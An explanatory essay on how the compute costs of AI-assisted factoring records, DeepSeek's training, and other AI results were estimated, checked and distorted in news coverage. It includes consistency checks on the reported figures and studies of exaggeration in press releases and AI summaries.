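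In *Universal Security* (2013), Arjen Lenstra, Thorsten Kleinjung and Emmanuel Thomé proposed measuring an attack on encryption by the amount of water that could be boiled with the energy it needs. That might be a swimming pool or a lake. This makes attacks on different kinds of encryption easier to compare, but the volume still shrinks whenever engineers build a more efficient chip.

### What RSA-260 cost

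kjfriedo, who summarized Lu's technical account, gives a breakdown of the GPU time. The last column of the table applies a price of $3.50 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-days | Share | Cost at $3.50 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 643 | 13% | $54,000 |
| Sieving | 3,813 | 77% | $320,000 |
| Linear algebra | 467 | 9% | $39,000 |
| Total | 4,923 | 100% | $414,000 |

The total is 13.5 GPU-years, or 4,923 GPU-days. At $3.50 an hour, that comes to $413,532, which rounds to Lu's estimate of $414,000. The estimate therefore leaves out Lu's salary, the cost of running Devin, failed experiments outside these stages, and any work on ordinary processors. The $100,000 that Anthropic reported for its attack on HAWK was instead the price of using the AI model, so comparing the two sums doesn't show which attack was cheaper.

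The price is reasonable if Lu's GPUs were similar to H100s, though kjfriedo does not say which GPUs they were. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) equates $10,000 on a cloud platform with roughly 2,500 H100 hours, or $4 an hour. Factoring RSA-260 would have cost $473,000 at that price, or $236,000 at the $2 an hour that the Chinese company DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip in 2024. GPU-days are therefore the better number to quote, as long as the author names the processor.

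Lu also wrote that the computation had "no marginal cost" because it ran on spare capacity that Cognition could not use for anything else. The $414,000 is consistent with this, because it is what someone without a spare cluster would have to pay to rent one. But one reader of his account, who had worked with distributed computing projects since the late 1990s, objected that the claim can't be literally true. Computers then used about the same power whether they were busy or idle, but modern chips draw much more when they are working, and the data centre has to remove the extra heat.

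The objection is correct, but the amount is small. If each GPU drew 600 watts more when busy than when idle, which is plausible for a large data-centre chip, 118,000 GPU-hours would use an extra 71,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents each, those would cost about $7,100 before cooling. With cooling, the computation cost Cognition perhaps $10,000 in extra electricity, while an outsider would have paid about $400,000 to run it. A headline could use either figure, and the choice would greatly affect readers' impression of who can afford an attack of this size.

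### Testing the figures from outside

The simplest check on Lu's figure is to compare it with the running time he reported. He said that sieving and linear algebra took 4,280 GPU-days and that the main computation lasted about two weeks. That requires about 300 GPUs running continuously, which is a believable number for an AI company to have spare.

Stephen Weis reported using about 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, on up to 2,048 GPUs for ten days. Running all 2,048 the whole time would have used 56 GPU-years. The reported 30 is about 54% of this maximum, or an average of 1,100 GPUs. A low-priority job that loses its machines whenever somebody else needs them could easily have such an average. A reported total above 56 GPU-years would have meant that at least one of his numbers was wrong.

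The known difficulty of factoring gives another check. The running time of the number field sieve grows roughly in proportion to

$$L(N)=\exp\left((64/9)^{1/3}\,(\ln N)^{1/3}\,(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

The exponent is 55.775 for RSA-260 and 56.731 for RSA-896. The difference is 0.956, and $e^{0.956}$ is about 2.6, so RSA-896 should need about 2.6 times as much work. The reported ratio is 30 to 13.5, or 2.2. To judge whether that is close enough, one can try the formula on earlier records:

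| Numbers compared | Predicted ratio of work | Reported figures | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 and RSA-240 | 2.2 | 2,000 and 900 core-years | 0.45 |
| RSA-240 and RSA-250 | 2.7 | 900 and 2,700 core-years | 3.0 |
| RSA-260 and RSA-896 | 2.6 | 13.5 and 30 GPU-years | 2.2 |

RSA-240 and RSA-250 are the best test of the formula, because the same team factored both within three months of each other and used the same reference processor. The formula was still off by about 10%. An error of about 15% is therefore no reason for suspicion when the two teams used different software and perhaps different GPUs, and Weis's "about 30" is a round number.

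The comparison with RSA-768 fails because the formula predicts how the work grows with the size of the number if everything else stays the same, and both algorithms and computers improved in the ten years between the two factorizations. RSA-240 is larger but took fewer core-years. The RSA-240 team estimated that better algorithms had made the work 3 to 4 times faster and better computers had made it 1.25 to 1.67 times faster, for a combined speed-up of 3.8 to 6.7 times. The predicted and reported ratios differ by a factor of 4.9, which is within that range.

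The size of Lu's matrix allows a different check, based on how fast a GPU can read its memory. The standard method multiplies the matrix by blocks of 64 vectors of zeros and ones, and needs roughly 25 million multiplications for a matrix with 656 million rows. The matrix has 98.4 billion non-zero entries, so at 8 bytes each, one multiplication moves about 790 gigabytes. Lu's 467 GPU-days are 40 million seconds, so each GPU would have to move about 500 gigabytes per second. Large data-centre GPUs can read 2,000 gigabytes per second or more, which leaves time for them to exchange results.

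These checks all show that the figures are consistent, but consistency is weaker evidence than a measurement. If Lu had used 20 GPU-years and Weis 45, the ratio would be 2.25, Weis would still be below his maximum of 56, and Lu would have needed about 500 GPUs, which is also believable. The checks would expose a figure that was wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not one that was wrong by half. The size and density of the matrix also come from Lu, so that check tests only whether his numbers are consistent with each other.

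### Comparison with RSA-250

The best-documented compute figure for factoring a large RSA number is still the one from 2020. The announcement that Schneier reproduced gives about 2,700 core-years for RSA-250, with 2,450 for sieving and 250 for the matrix, and names the processor, the Intel Xeon Gold 6130 at 2.1 GHz. The result has six named authors, who used open-source software that anyone can run on the same chip.

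Even this number is partly an estimate, because the computation ran on tens of thousands of machines around the world and the team converted their time into years on the reference processor. Totals can also depend on what a team includes. The announcement reproduced in Schneier (2019), *RSA-240 Factored*, lists 800 core-years for sieving and 100 for the matrix, while the team's later paper gives a total of about 1,000. The announcement doesn't list polynomial selection separately, which may explain most of the difference.

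Excluding polynomial selection, sieving took 89% of the time in Lu's breakdown for RSA-260, close to the 91% for RSA-250. Someone inventing figures could have copied this proportion, but an honest mistake in one stage, such as counting only half the GPUs, would probably have changed it.

The two records also allow a rough conversion between core-years and GPU-years. The formula predicts that RSA-260 needs 2.6 times the work of RSA-250, or about 7,000 core-years on the Xeon. Thomé's estimate in Scientific American of roughly three times the work gives about 8,100 core-years. Lu did the same stages in 11.7 GPU-years, so each of his GPUs must have done the work of about 600 to 700 Xeon cores.

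This ratio is nine or ten times the 68 for RSA-100. Newer GPUs and older, slower Xeon cores could explain part of the difference. The rest would have to come from how well Lu and Devin rewrote the software. Weis's figures imply a similar ratio of about 600, which makes Lu's more believable because Weis and Claude adapted the software separately.

kjfriedo reports Lu's own estimate that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold compared with the best public methods. If Lu was comparing his work with the software used for RSA-250, this depends on the price of an ordinary core. Scaling up from RSA-250, the sieving would have taken about 56 million core-hours. At 6 cents an hour that is about ten times Lu's $320,000, but at 2 cents it is only 3.5 times as much. The "tenfold" is a statement about prices as well as programming.

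Cognition has published its source code, so other people can replace some of these inferences with measurements. Lu's figure of 13.85 billion relations in 3,813 GPU-days is about 42 per second for each GPU. Someone with the same model of GPU could run the program on a few random samples from the sieving range, with his polynomials and settings, and count the relations. This would take a few hours and cost perhaps $50. If the rate were near 42, the sieving figure would no longer depend only on Lu's report. The same test for RSA-896 would need Weis's code.

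### The 30 GPU-years in other people's work

The page where Weis announced RSA-896 had no compute figure when it was archived on 20 September. The figure of 30 GPU-years seems to have come from his 19 September posts on X, which encyclopedia entries cite as the source.

Later writers often link to the page instead. On 5 December, Eisele (2026) wrote in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that it took "ten days and about 30 GPU-years" to factor RSA-896, and linked the words "factor RSA-896" to Weis's page. *Is RSA broken?* links to the same page beside the same figure. A reader who follows either link to check the number may find only the factors. Weis did give the figure, but the links make it look as though the page documents it.

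*Is RSA broken?* handles the figure's origin better than most sites by marking it "Source reported". It labels RSA-260 and RSA-896 "Verified" and RSA-250 "Corroborated", a lower rating, but the "Verified" label covers only the factors. For compute figures, RSA-250 should rank above the other two because it has the named processor and the longer public record.

The site also uses the 30 GPU-years to estimate the work for RSA-2048, which is as long as many keys in current use. Its calculation has two steps:

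1. By the scaling formula, RSA-2048 is about $2^{35}$, or 35 billion, times as hard as RSA-896.
2. Multiplying this by 30 GPU-years gives about $10^{12}$, or a trillion, GPU-years.

The site warns that the result is an extrapolation, not a measured benchmark. The formula omits smaller terms and ignores the limits of memory and the linear algebra. These problems make no practical difference for RSA-2048, because the attack would still take a billion GPU-years even if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

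The starting figure matters much more for 1024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. By the same formula, factoring one takes 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, which would cost about $28 million at Lu's price. If Weis had actually used 45 GPU-years, it would cost $41 million, and if he had used 15, it would cost $14 million. Some criminals and many governments could afford any of these sums, but they could afford to attack more targets at the lowest one. The method that Google DeepMind's agents found in November would reduce the cost further.

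Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, explained in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are necessary to update "cryptographic security parameters and key size recommendations". People who set these standards need to know how the amount of computation required is changing, as well as which number has been factored. A figure in GPU-years that doesn't name the GPU is a poor basis for that, because a standards body reading it in 2030 won't know whether the chip was already old in 2026.

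Current plans for retiring RSA don't depend on Weis's figure. *Is RSA broken?* lists NIST's schedule, which discourages RSA after 2030 and forbids it after 2035 in the systems covered. NIST is mainly preparing for quantum computers, which would break RSA by a different method.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

One of the most widely repeated cost figures in AI comes from a table in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its language model DeepSeek-V3. The company reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total was $5.576 million.

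The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* stated that its cost figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and smaller experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure is based on a rental price for GPUs rather than DeepSeek's actual payments, so it does not show how much the company spent on buying them. It also excludes salaries.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built by training V3 further. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and journalists looked for its cost. Many reports used the $5.6 million figure from the V3 paper, and some presented it as DeepSeek's total spending. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies still needed so many expensive chips.

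The $5.6 million figure was wrong for R1 because it left out the extra training that turned V3 into R1 and the research behind both models. DeepSeek did not give a figure for the extra training until September 2025, when it reported $294,000 in a *Nature* paper on R1, again at $2 per GPU-hour. Some headlines then gave $294,000 as the cost of training R1, but that amount excludes the cost of training V3. The two official runs together come to about $5.9 million, and the cost of the experiments remains unknown.

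Outsiders can check the GPU-hours for V3 without any help from the company. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOPs for each parameter and each token of text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. When the model processes a token, it does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

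$$6 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 14.8\times10^{12} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

The main part of the training took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each GPU averaged about 340 trillion FLOPs per second. The H800 can reach about 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, a common training format, so DeepSeek used about 35% of the chip's capacity. Large training runs often achieve 30% to 50%, which makes the figure credible. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format that doubles the chip's maximum, and by that standard it used about 17%.

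The same calculation gives a lower limit of about 460,000 GPU-hours for the training, assuming the full 8-bit speed and no interruptions. A company that claimed 200,000 would have to be wrong about the hours, the model or the amount of text.

This check is stronger than the ones for RSA-260 because DeepSeek released the model, so anyone can count its parameters. But the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens comes only from the company. If the true number were twice as high, the GPUs would have run at 70% of their 16-bit maximum, which would be surprising but not impossible with 8-bit arithmetic. The check also doesn't show whether $5.6 million was a reasonable figure for the cost of building such a model, which was the claim that moved the stock market.

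### Estimates when the developer says nothing

Many AI companies publish no compute figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models with estimates of their training compute. Its researchers either work out the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text, as in the calculation for V3, or multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use. When they have the information for both methods, they can check one estimate against the other.

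Epoch AI also labels how far an estimate may be from the truth. It intends the true value to fall within the stated range about 90% of the time:

| Label | Range around the estimate |
|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher |
| Speculative | about 30 times lower to 30 times higher |

For a "speculative" estimate of $10^{25}$ FLOPs, the true value could be anywhere between about $3\times10^{23}$ and $3\times10^{26}$. Even a "confident" estimate allows a ninefold difference between the top and bottom of its range, which may surprise readers who see only a single point on a chart.

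These labels would be useful for the RSA records too. Readers can learn from "source reported" where a number came from, but not how wrong it might be. A full entry for RSA-260 could read "13.5 GPU-years, reported by Lu, probably correct within a factor of three", with the GPU model added. A journalist could copy this one-line entry without having to judge the evidence.

Outside estimates can be badly wrong when the developer has left out a detail. In 2019, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, by Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimated the carbon emissions from a Google project that used software to search for a better language model design. The estimate was 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars produce in their lifetimes, including fuel. Newspapers often repeated the comparison with cars, sometimes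 as if it applied to training any AI model.

In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a corrected emissions figure of 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, which meant the earlier estimate was 88 times too high. Strubell's team had assumed that Google tested each candidate design at full size, but Google had used a much smaller model for the search. That assumption made the estimate almost 19 times too high. The team had also assumed typical hardware and average American data centres, and Google's were nearly five times better for this work.

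Strubell's assumptions were reasonable given what Google had published, and the company could have prevented the mistake by reporting its energy use in the original paper. Google's correction has the same weakness as Lu's GPU-days, since only the company could see the records. But Patterson and colleagues explained which assumptions were wrong and by how much, so other researchers could at least check the arithmetic and avoid the same error in later estimates.

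## How news coverage changes claims

Journalists often have to describe an AI-assisted result before its developer has explained it, and then fit the description into a headline. Some of the resulting mistakes exaggerate the AI's contribution, and others obscure it.

### Scientific American on RSA-260

Scientific American reported on RSA-260 within days of Eric Lu's post and before his technical account came out. Much of the report is still accurate. The magazine told readers how to check the factor, quoted Emmanuel Thomé's estimate of the cost, explained that RSA keys in real use are more than twice as long, and disclosed that neither Lu nor his employer had replied to its request for comment.

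Scientific American wrote that Lu had presumably been "randomly sampling primes" and dividing RSA-260 by each one until one divided it evenly. About $3 \times 10^{127}$ primes have 130 digits, and only two of them divide RSA-260. A billion computers, each testing a trillion primes per second, would have tested about $2 \times 10^{28}$ primes in the seven months that another Cognition engineer said the work may have taken. The chance of hitting either factor would have been about one in $10^{99}$.

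Thomé's estimate, printed in the same article, was already evidence against the guess that Lu had been testing primes at random. He expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, which is reasonable for the number field sieve. But the factors of RSA-250 have 125 digits and those of RSA-260 have 130, and there are almost 100,000 times as many 130-digit primes as 125-digit primes. Random testing should have increased the computation by almost the same factor.

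A misunderstanding of sieving may explain why nobody at the magazine noticed. The article describes sieving as removing nonprime numbers so that only primes are left to test. This fairly describes the sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient way to list primes, but the number field sieve collects relations and combines them instead of working through candidate factors. A reader who confuses the two could easily mistake random testing for a cruder version of the previous record holders' method. The reporter has a doctorate in computer science, so technical training doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake.

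The article also presented Lu's feat as an exception to the trend of AI-powered mathematics because it "seemingly did not make use of any AI". It mentioned conflicting reports from Devin, the agent that had in fact helped with the code, only in parentheses. Cognition's staff were partly to blame, because Lu had joked about paper and pencil and his colleague had said that he tested primes "by hand". The reporter was on a deadline and had those two remarks but no reply from the company.

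On 9 September the magazine corrected a different sentence but left both mistakes in place. A copy of the article from 28 September shows no later correction.

### The lattice rumours

In late November 2026, reporters had only rumours that an AI company had broken important encryption, whereas those covering RSA-260 had a number they could divide to check the claim.

Scott Aaronson's blog was the source for much of the early coverage. On 25 November, he wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI labs were holding back at least one "bombshell" in code-breaking. He had heard this from several people he considered reliable. He was much less confident about what the discoveries were, and he worried that exact statements had been distorted in "a game of Telephone".

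Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had specific information that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result, which would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard many rumours about more dangerous discoveries, but had no specific information about them. Most of the post is an imaginary phone call from a financial journalist, who asks whether the proof of "VP=VPN" breaks cryptography and then which cryptocurrencies to buy.

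On 28 November, Axios published *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), whose full headline ended with "too dangerous to publish". According to the summary line, an AI solution to P vs. NP would endanger "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets".

P vs. NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Factoring is one such problem, so a practical method for solving all of them would break RSA and most other encryption. But AI could also solve P vs. NP by proving that no such general method exists (P ≠ NP), which would not break any encryption. The recent VP and VNP results point towards this answer, and three days before the Axios story, Aaronson wrote that he felt a proof of it was not far off. The summary line left out that the answer might be good for encryption.

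Over the weekend the rumour became more specific but no better supported. In most versions Anthropic had now cracked RSA-2048, according to *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026), on the news site Futurism. The Guardian speculated about exposed bank transactions and diplomatic cables, though it prefaced this with "Depending on what has been discovered". On 30 November the New York Post ran a story about how AI could soon "lock pick much of the internet". One of Aaronson's readers congratulated him on appearing in it, "even if somewhat misquoted".

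Aaronson also took much of the blame. He reported that hundreds of people had attacked him on social media, many of them for spreading rumours, and that one had demanded that his university fire him. A Financial Times newsletter complained about his post. A reader's comment quotes Aaronson's original wording, which said the newspaper had called *him* "very annoying". The reader pointed out that the newsletter had said this about the blog post, and the sentence now reads "called my post". Even people who are careful about wording and angry about being misrepresented can make this kind of mistake.

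The criticism of Aaronson was mostly unfair, because he had labelled his rumours as rumours and said how sure he was of each part. A fairer complaint is that a writer with his following could have predicted that people would repeat "bombshell" more widely than the caveats around it.

### After the lattice papers appeared

Anthropic published the lattice papers on the evening of 30 November. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, the company said its method beats earlier ones only for very large key sizes and has no practical consequences for today's security systems. The company also said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

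The outside reviewers described the attack as "galactic", a computer science term for a method that outperforms others only on problems too large ever to occur. Suppose that an old attack takes $2^n$ steps and a new one takes $n^{100}$. The new attack is faster once $n$ is above about 996, but at $n = 256$ it needs $2^{800}$ steps and the old one needs $2^{256}$. A mathematician can truthfully call the new attack a great advance even though the old one is still faster at breaking real keys.

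The web address of The Guardian's 30 November story contains the words "cracked encryption designed to protect against quantum computers", but "cracked" is the wrong word for this result. The Wall Street Journal's address has the milder "finds crack in quantum-proof encryption standards", which is defensible because the result did expose a theoretical weakness. Newsroom America, a small site retelling another outlet's report, put the main limitation in its headline, which shows that a third-hand account can be more accurate than original reporting.

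Where a qualification appears also matters, because many readers won't reach one that comes late in an article. *Quantum Computing Encryption Circle Jerk* (Bode, 2026), a hostile review of the coverage, complains that NPR waited until its ninth paragraph to explain that the attack was completely impractical. Three independent researchers had told NPR this.

Bode's quotation from NPR also shows how a number can change when text is copied. In his copy, the attack requires a quantum computer with "at least 21000" qubits, the units in which such a machine stores information. The intended number must be $2^{1000}$, with the exponent's superscript formatting lost. Engineers could plausibly build a machine with 21,000 qubits, but never one with $2^{1000}$. An attentive reader can spot the error because the next sentence in his copy compares the machine with the number of atoms in the observable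 universe, which is only about $10^{80}$.

The same sentence may contain another error. The reviewers' published assessment gives $2^{1000}$ as a lower limit on *operations*, the steps a computer performs, and a small machine can perform many steps if it runs for long enough. Either the researchers gave NPR a separate estimate of the machine's size, or someone changed operations to qubits. The attack is impossible in practice either way, but the comparison with atoms is justified only if the attack requires that many qubits.

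Sceptical writers made mistakes too. Tangermann called quantum computers "still entirely hypothetical", although small ones exist. NIST had finished both of the affected standards in 2024, and browsers already use one of them, but Tangermann wrote that they "are being developed". *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026), a cryptographer's essay for Newsweek, described the puzzles behind them as still being designed. Aaronson gave better reasons to stay calm. The attack would be impractical even on a working quantum computer, and the systems that use lattice encryption today apparently don't rely on it alone.

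Tangermann also attributed to the engineer Keegan Ryan the view that nobody can check whether the weaknesses exist, because nobody has a suitable quantum computer. Even without one, mathematicians can check the argument that the attack works. They did this in the 1990s for Peter Shor's quantum method of factoring, long before anyone had a machine to try it on.

### The rumours that had something behind them

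Tangermann's article of 1 December called Anthropic's revelation "a total nothing burger". This was about right for the immediate danger from the lattice papers. But many readers would have concluded that the other rumours were empty too, and evidence against that emerged within a day.

On 2 December the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking, and two other government bodies confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". This careful wording would still be true if the threat were immediate for a few targets, or became widespread in a few years.

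News reports were less careful, overstating both the threat and the case against it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) began by saying that, according to the government, AI models were getting closer to cracking "the encryption that underpins all of modern life", though the joint statement had referred only to "some" encryption. The article's subheading said that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, which was a strong claim because the experts had not seen the details of the discoveries.

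*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a post on a privacy researcher's blog, gave the clearest account from that week. It pointed out that people were mixing up two stories: the published lattice papers, which outside cryptographers had assessed, and the private disclosures, which the public knew almost nothing about. NIST added to the confusion on 3 December by stating that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian read this statement as covering only the lattice papers, but a hurried reader would take it as a response to the private disclosures.

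Soghoian then listed who had offered clues about those discoveries:

- **Matthew Prince**, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption were affected.
- **Filippo Valsorda**, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
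- **Bruce Schneier** added to a post that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of these curves, was broken, and noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.
- **Rob Joyce**, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories.

Only some of these people may have had inside information, and Valsorda openly presented a deduction. Schneier's warning about vocabulary is especially useful because cryptographers often call a scheme "broken" once somebody finds an attack faster than its designers intended, even if that attack would take longer than the age of the universe. A headline that repeats "broken" without explaining it will mislead nearly everyone outside the field.

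Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their findings on 5 December. In *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto*, Ferris (2026) used the companies' own word, "weaknesses", in the headline and told readers at the top that the companies were withholding details. A newsletter, BagheeraAltered (2026), added "critical" in its headline, *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, but also listed missing details, such as the cost of an attack, that anyone would need to justify that word.

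On 7 December The New York Times reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and cryptocurrency wallets. The companies had not named the affected schemes, so this detail comes from the newspaper's sources. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) repeated the newspaper's account that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI reproduced the finding in November. Tangermann had dismissed the story a week earlier. His two articles concern different discoveries, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but few people who read only the earlier one would have expected the later report.

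Rumours can also move share prices before anyone checks them. Tangermann reported that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday of the lattice announcement, and attributed the rise to investors' alarm about broken encryption. That explanation is plausible, but the price alone isn't enough to show why people bought. A misreading of DeepSeek's cost figure had helped to push Nvidia's shares down by a similar percentage.

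### The superbug story

With the lattice papers, reporters mostly had trouble with how practical a result was. In February 2025 the trouble was with novelty.

On 19 February 2025, Google announced AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model that propose, criticize and rank research hypotheses. The BBC's headline the next day was "AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years". The scientists were José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London, who had not yet published their answer.

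The team studies stretches of DNA that move from one bacterium to another and can carry genes that make bacteria more dangerous. Some of these stretches build their own protein shell to travel in, but they have no tail, the part that attaches to a new cell and injects the DNA. They have to get one from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A phage's tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, so it was unclear how identical stretches of DNA had reached many different species. The team found that the shells can pick up tails from various phages, and each kind of tail lets the DNA into different bacteria.

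Penadés gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle. Two days later it returned five hypotheses and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. He was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not.

The headline still exaggerated in two ways. The Imperial team had spent much of those years on experiments to prove the answer, and the AI did none. "Superbug problem" also suggests a cure or treatment, but the question was how certain pieces of DNA spread.

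In March, New Scientist further qualified the claim by reporting that the co-scientist had been given the team's 2023 paper on how these stretches of DNA steal phage tails. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine. When the paper came out, the researchers thought that the shells could use tails only from phages in the same cell. They later found that the shells could also pick up tails outside it. The AI may have succeeded because it did not apply the supposed limit that had misled the researchers.

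Even after this correction, the result is an achievement. Specialists had found it difficult to put the published pieces together, and the AI ranked the right combination above four others. But combining the researchers' earlier findings in a new way is very different from solving a problem from scratch, and the BBC's readers could not have told from the headline which the AI had done. The story also described success on a single question and didn't report how often the system's top-ranked hypothesis is wrong.

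### The paper that MIT disowned

Reporters can also mislead people by accurately describing an unreliable paper. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a large American company that introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company's new product prototypes increased by 17%. The best scientists gained far more than the weakest.

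Economists and policymakers had been looking for numbers like these, and The Wall Street Journal, Nature's news pages and other outlets covered the study. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it, and Autor told the Journal that he was "floored".

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who passed them on to MIT. On 16 May the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion and said that the author was no longer at MIT. It did not say publicly what its review had found, citing student privacy.

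The headline figures came from a single author, the company was anonymous, and no reader could see the data. Before publishing, a journalist could have asked whether the company would confirm, even privately, that the experiment took place. A few people there must have been able to confirm a randomized trial of more than a thousand employees.

Many people have probably learned the 44% figure without hearing of MIT's statement. MIT's withdrawal of support in May 2025 didn't change the articles and slides that had already cited the paper, so anyone who finds the figure today has to check whether the paper is still considered reliable.

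### How common exaggeration is

These stories are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often news distorts research. To measure that, researchers have to compare a large sample of stories with their sources.

Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and 668 related news stories. Their study, *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (*BMJ*, 2014), counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, an article might report that people who drink more coffee have fewer strokes, and a press release might claim that coffee prevents strokes.

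| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the press release contained it | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases, though journalists added some, as the last column shows. The study was observational, so it can't prove that a more careful press release would have led to a more careful story. Press officers and journalists may independently tend to exaggerate some of the same findings.

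Rachel Adams and colleagues later tested this in a randomized trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of Causality in Health News* (2019). They proposed more accurate headlines and claims for some press releases and added explicit caveats to others. Press offices didn't always accept the changes, which weakened the test. When the researchers compared the final versions, news headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the press release's headline did, and 32% if it did not. The careful versions received about as much coverage as the others, so dropping caveats may not attract more reporters.

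These percentages come from health news and don't transfer directly to AI, but the mechanism probably does. Kevin Weil's post about ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems was equivalent to an exaggerated press release, and journalists didn't have to add anything to it. AI news is harder to cover in one respect. Reporters on health research could check a press release against the journal article, but a company's blog post may have no supporting material that outsiders can read.

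People increasingly get their news and science from AI summaries, which have similar faults. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts to see whether the conclusions had become broader. A typical change was from "the treatment worked in these patients" to "the treatment works". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. Models did this more often when they were told to avoid inaccuracies.

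The same study found that models' summaries were much more likely to overgeneralize than summaries written by people, with an odds ratio of 4.85. Odds compare the cases in which something happens with those in which it doesn't, so reporting this ratio as "almost five times as often" is an easy mistake to make. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralized, for example, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21 for the models' summaries, which means about 55% of them would overgeneralize, less than three times the human rate.

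For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

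The broadcasters have a stake in this result because AI assistants compete with them for readers, and their own journalists did the grading. The models in both studies are also old, so the error rates may have changed a lot. But even a better model can repeat mistakes in its sources. For example, an assistant that faithfully summarizes Scientific American's article will say that Lu seemingly used no AI.

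### Types of error

The mistakes in these stories fall into a few types, and they don't all favour AI companies.

| Type of error | Example | Effect on how capable the AI seems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | Scientific American's guess that Lu tested random primes | Lower |
| Wrong actor | Scientific American's statement that Lu seemingly used no AI | Lower |
| Lost qualification | "Cracked" as a description of the lattice attack | Higher |
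| Inflated novelty | The BBC's headline about superbugs | Higher |
| Dismissal of a true claim | Treating the encryption rumours as empty after the lattice papers | Lower |

News coverage can give too much credit to either the person or the AI. Scientific American gave Lu all the credit for RSA-260, while the Japanese headline about RSA-896 gave all the credit to Claude. Such errors are common because it is hard to write a good headline saying that a person and an AI produced a result together in unknown proportions.

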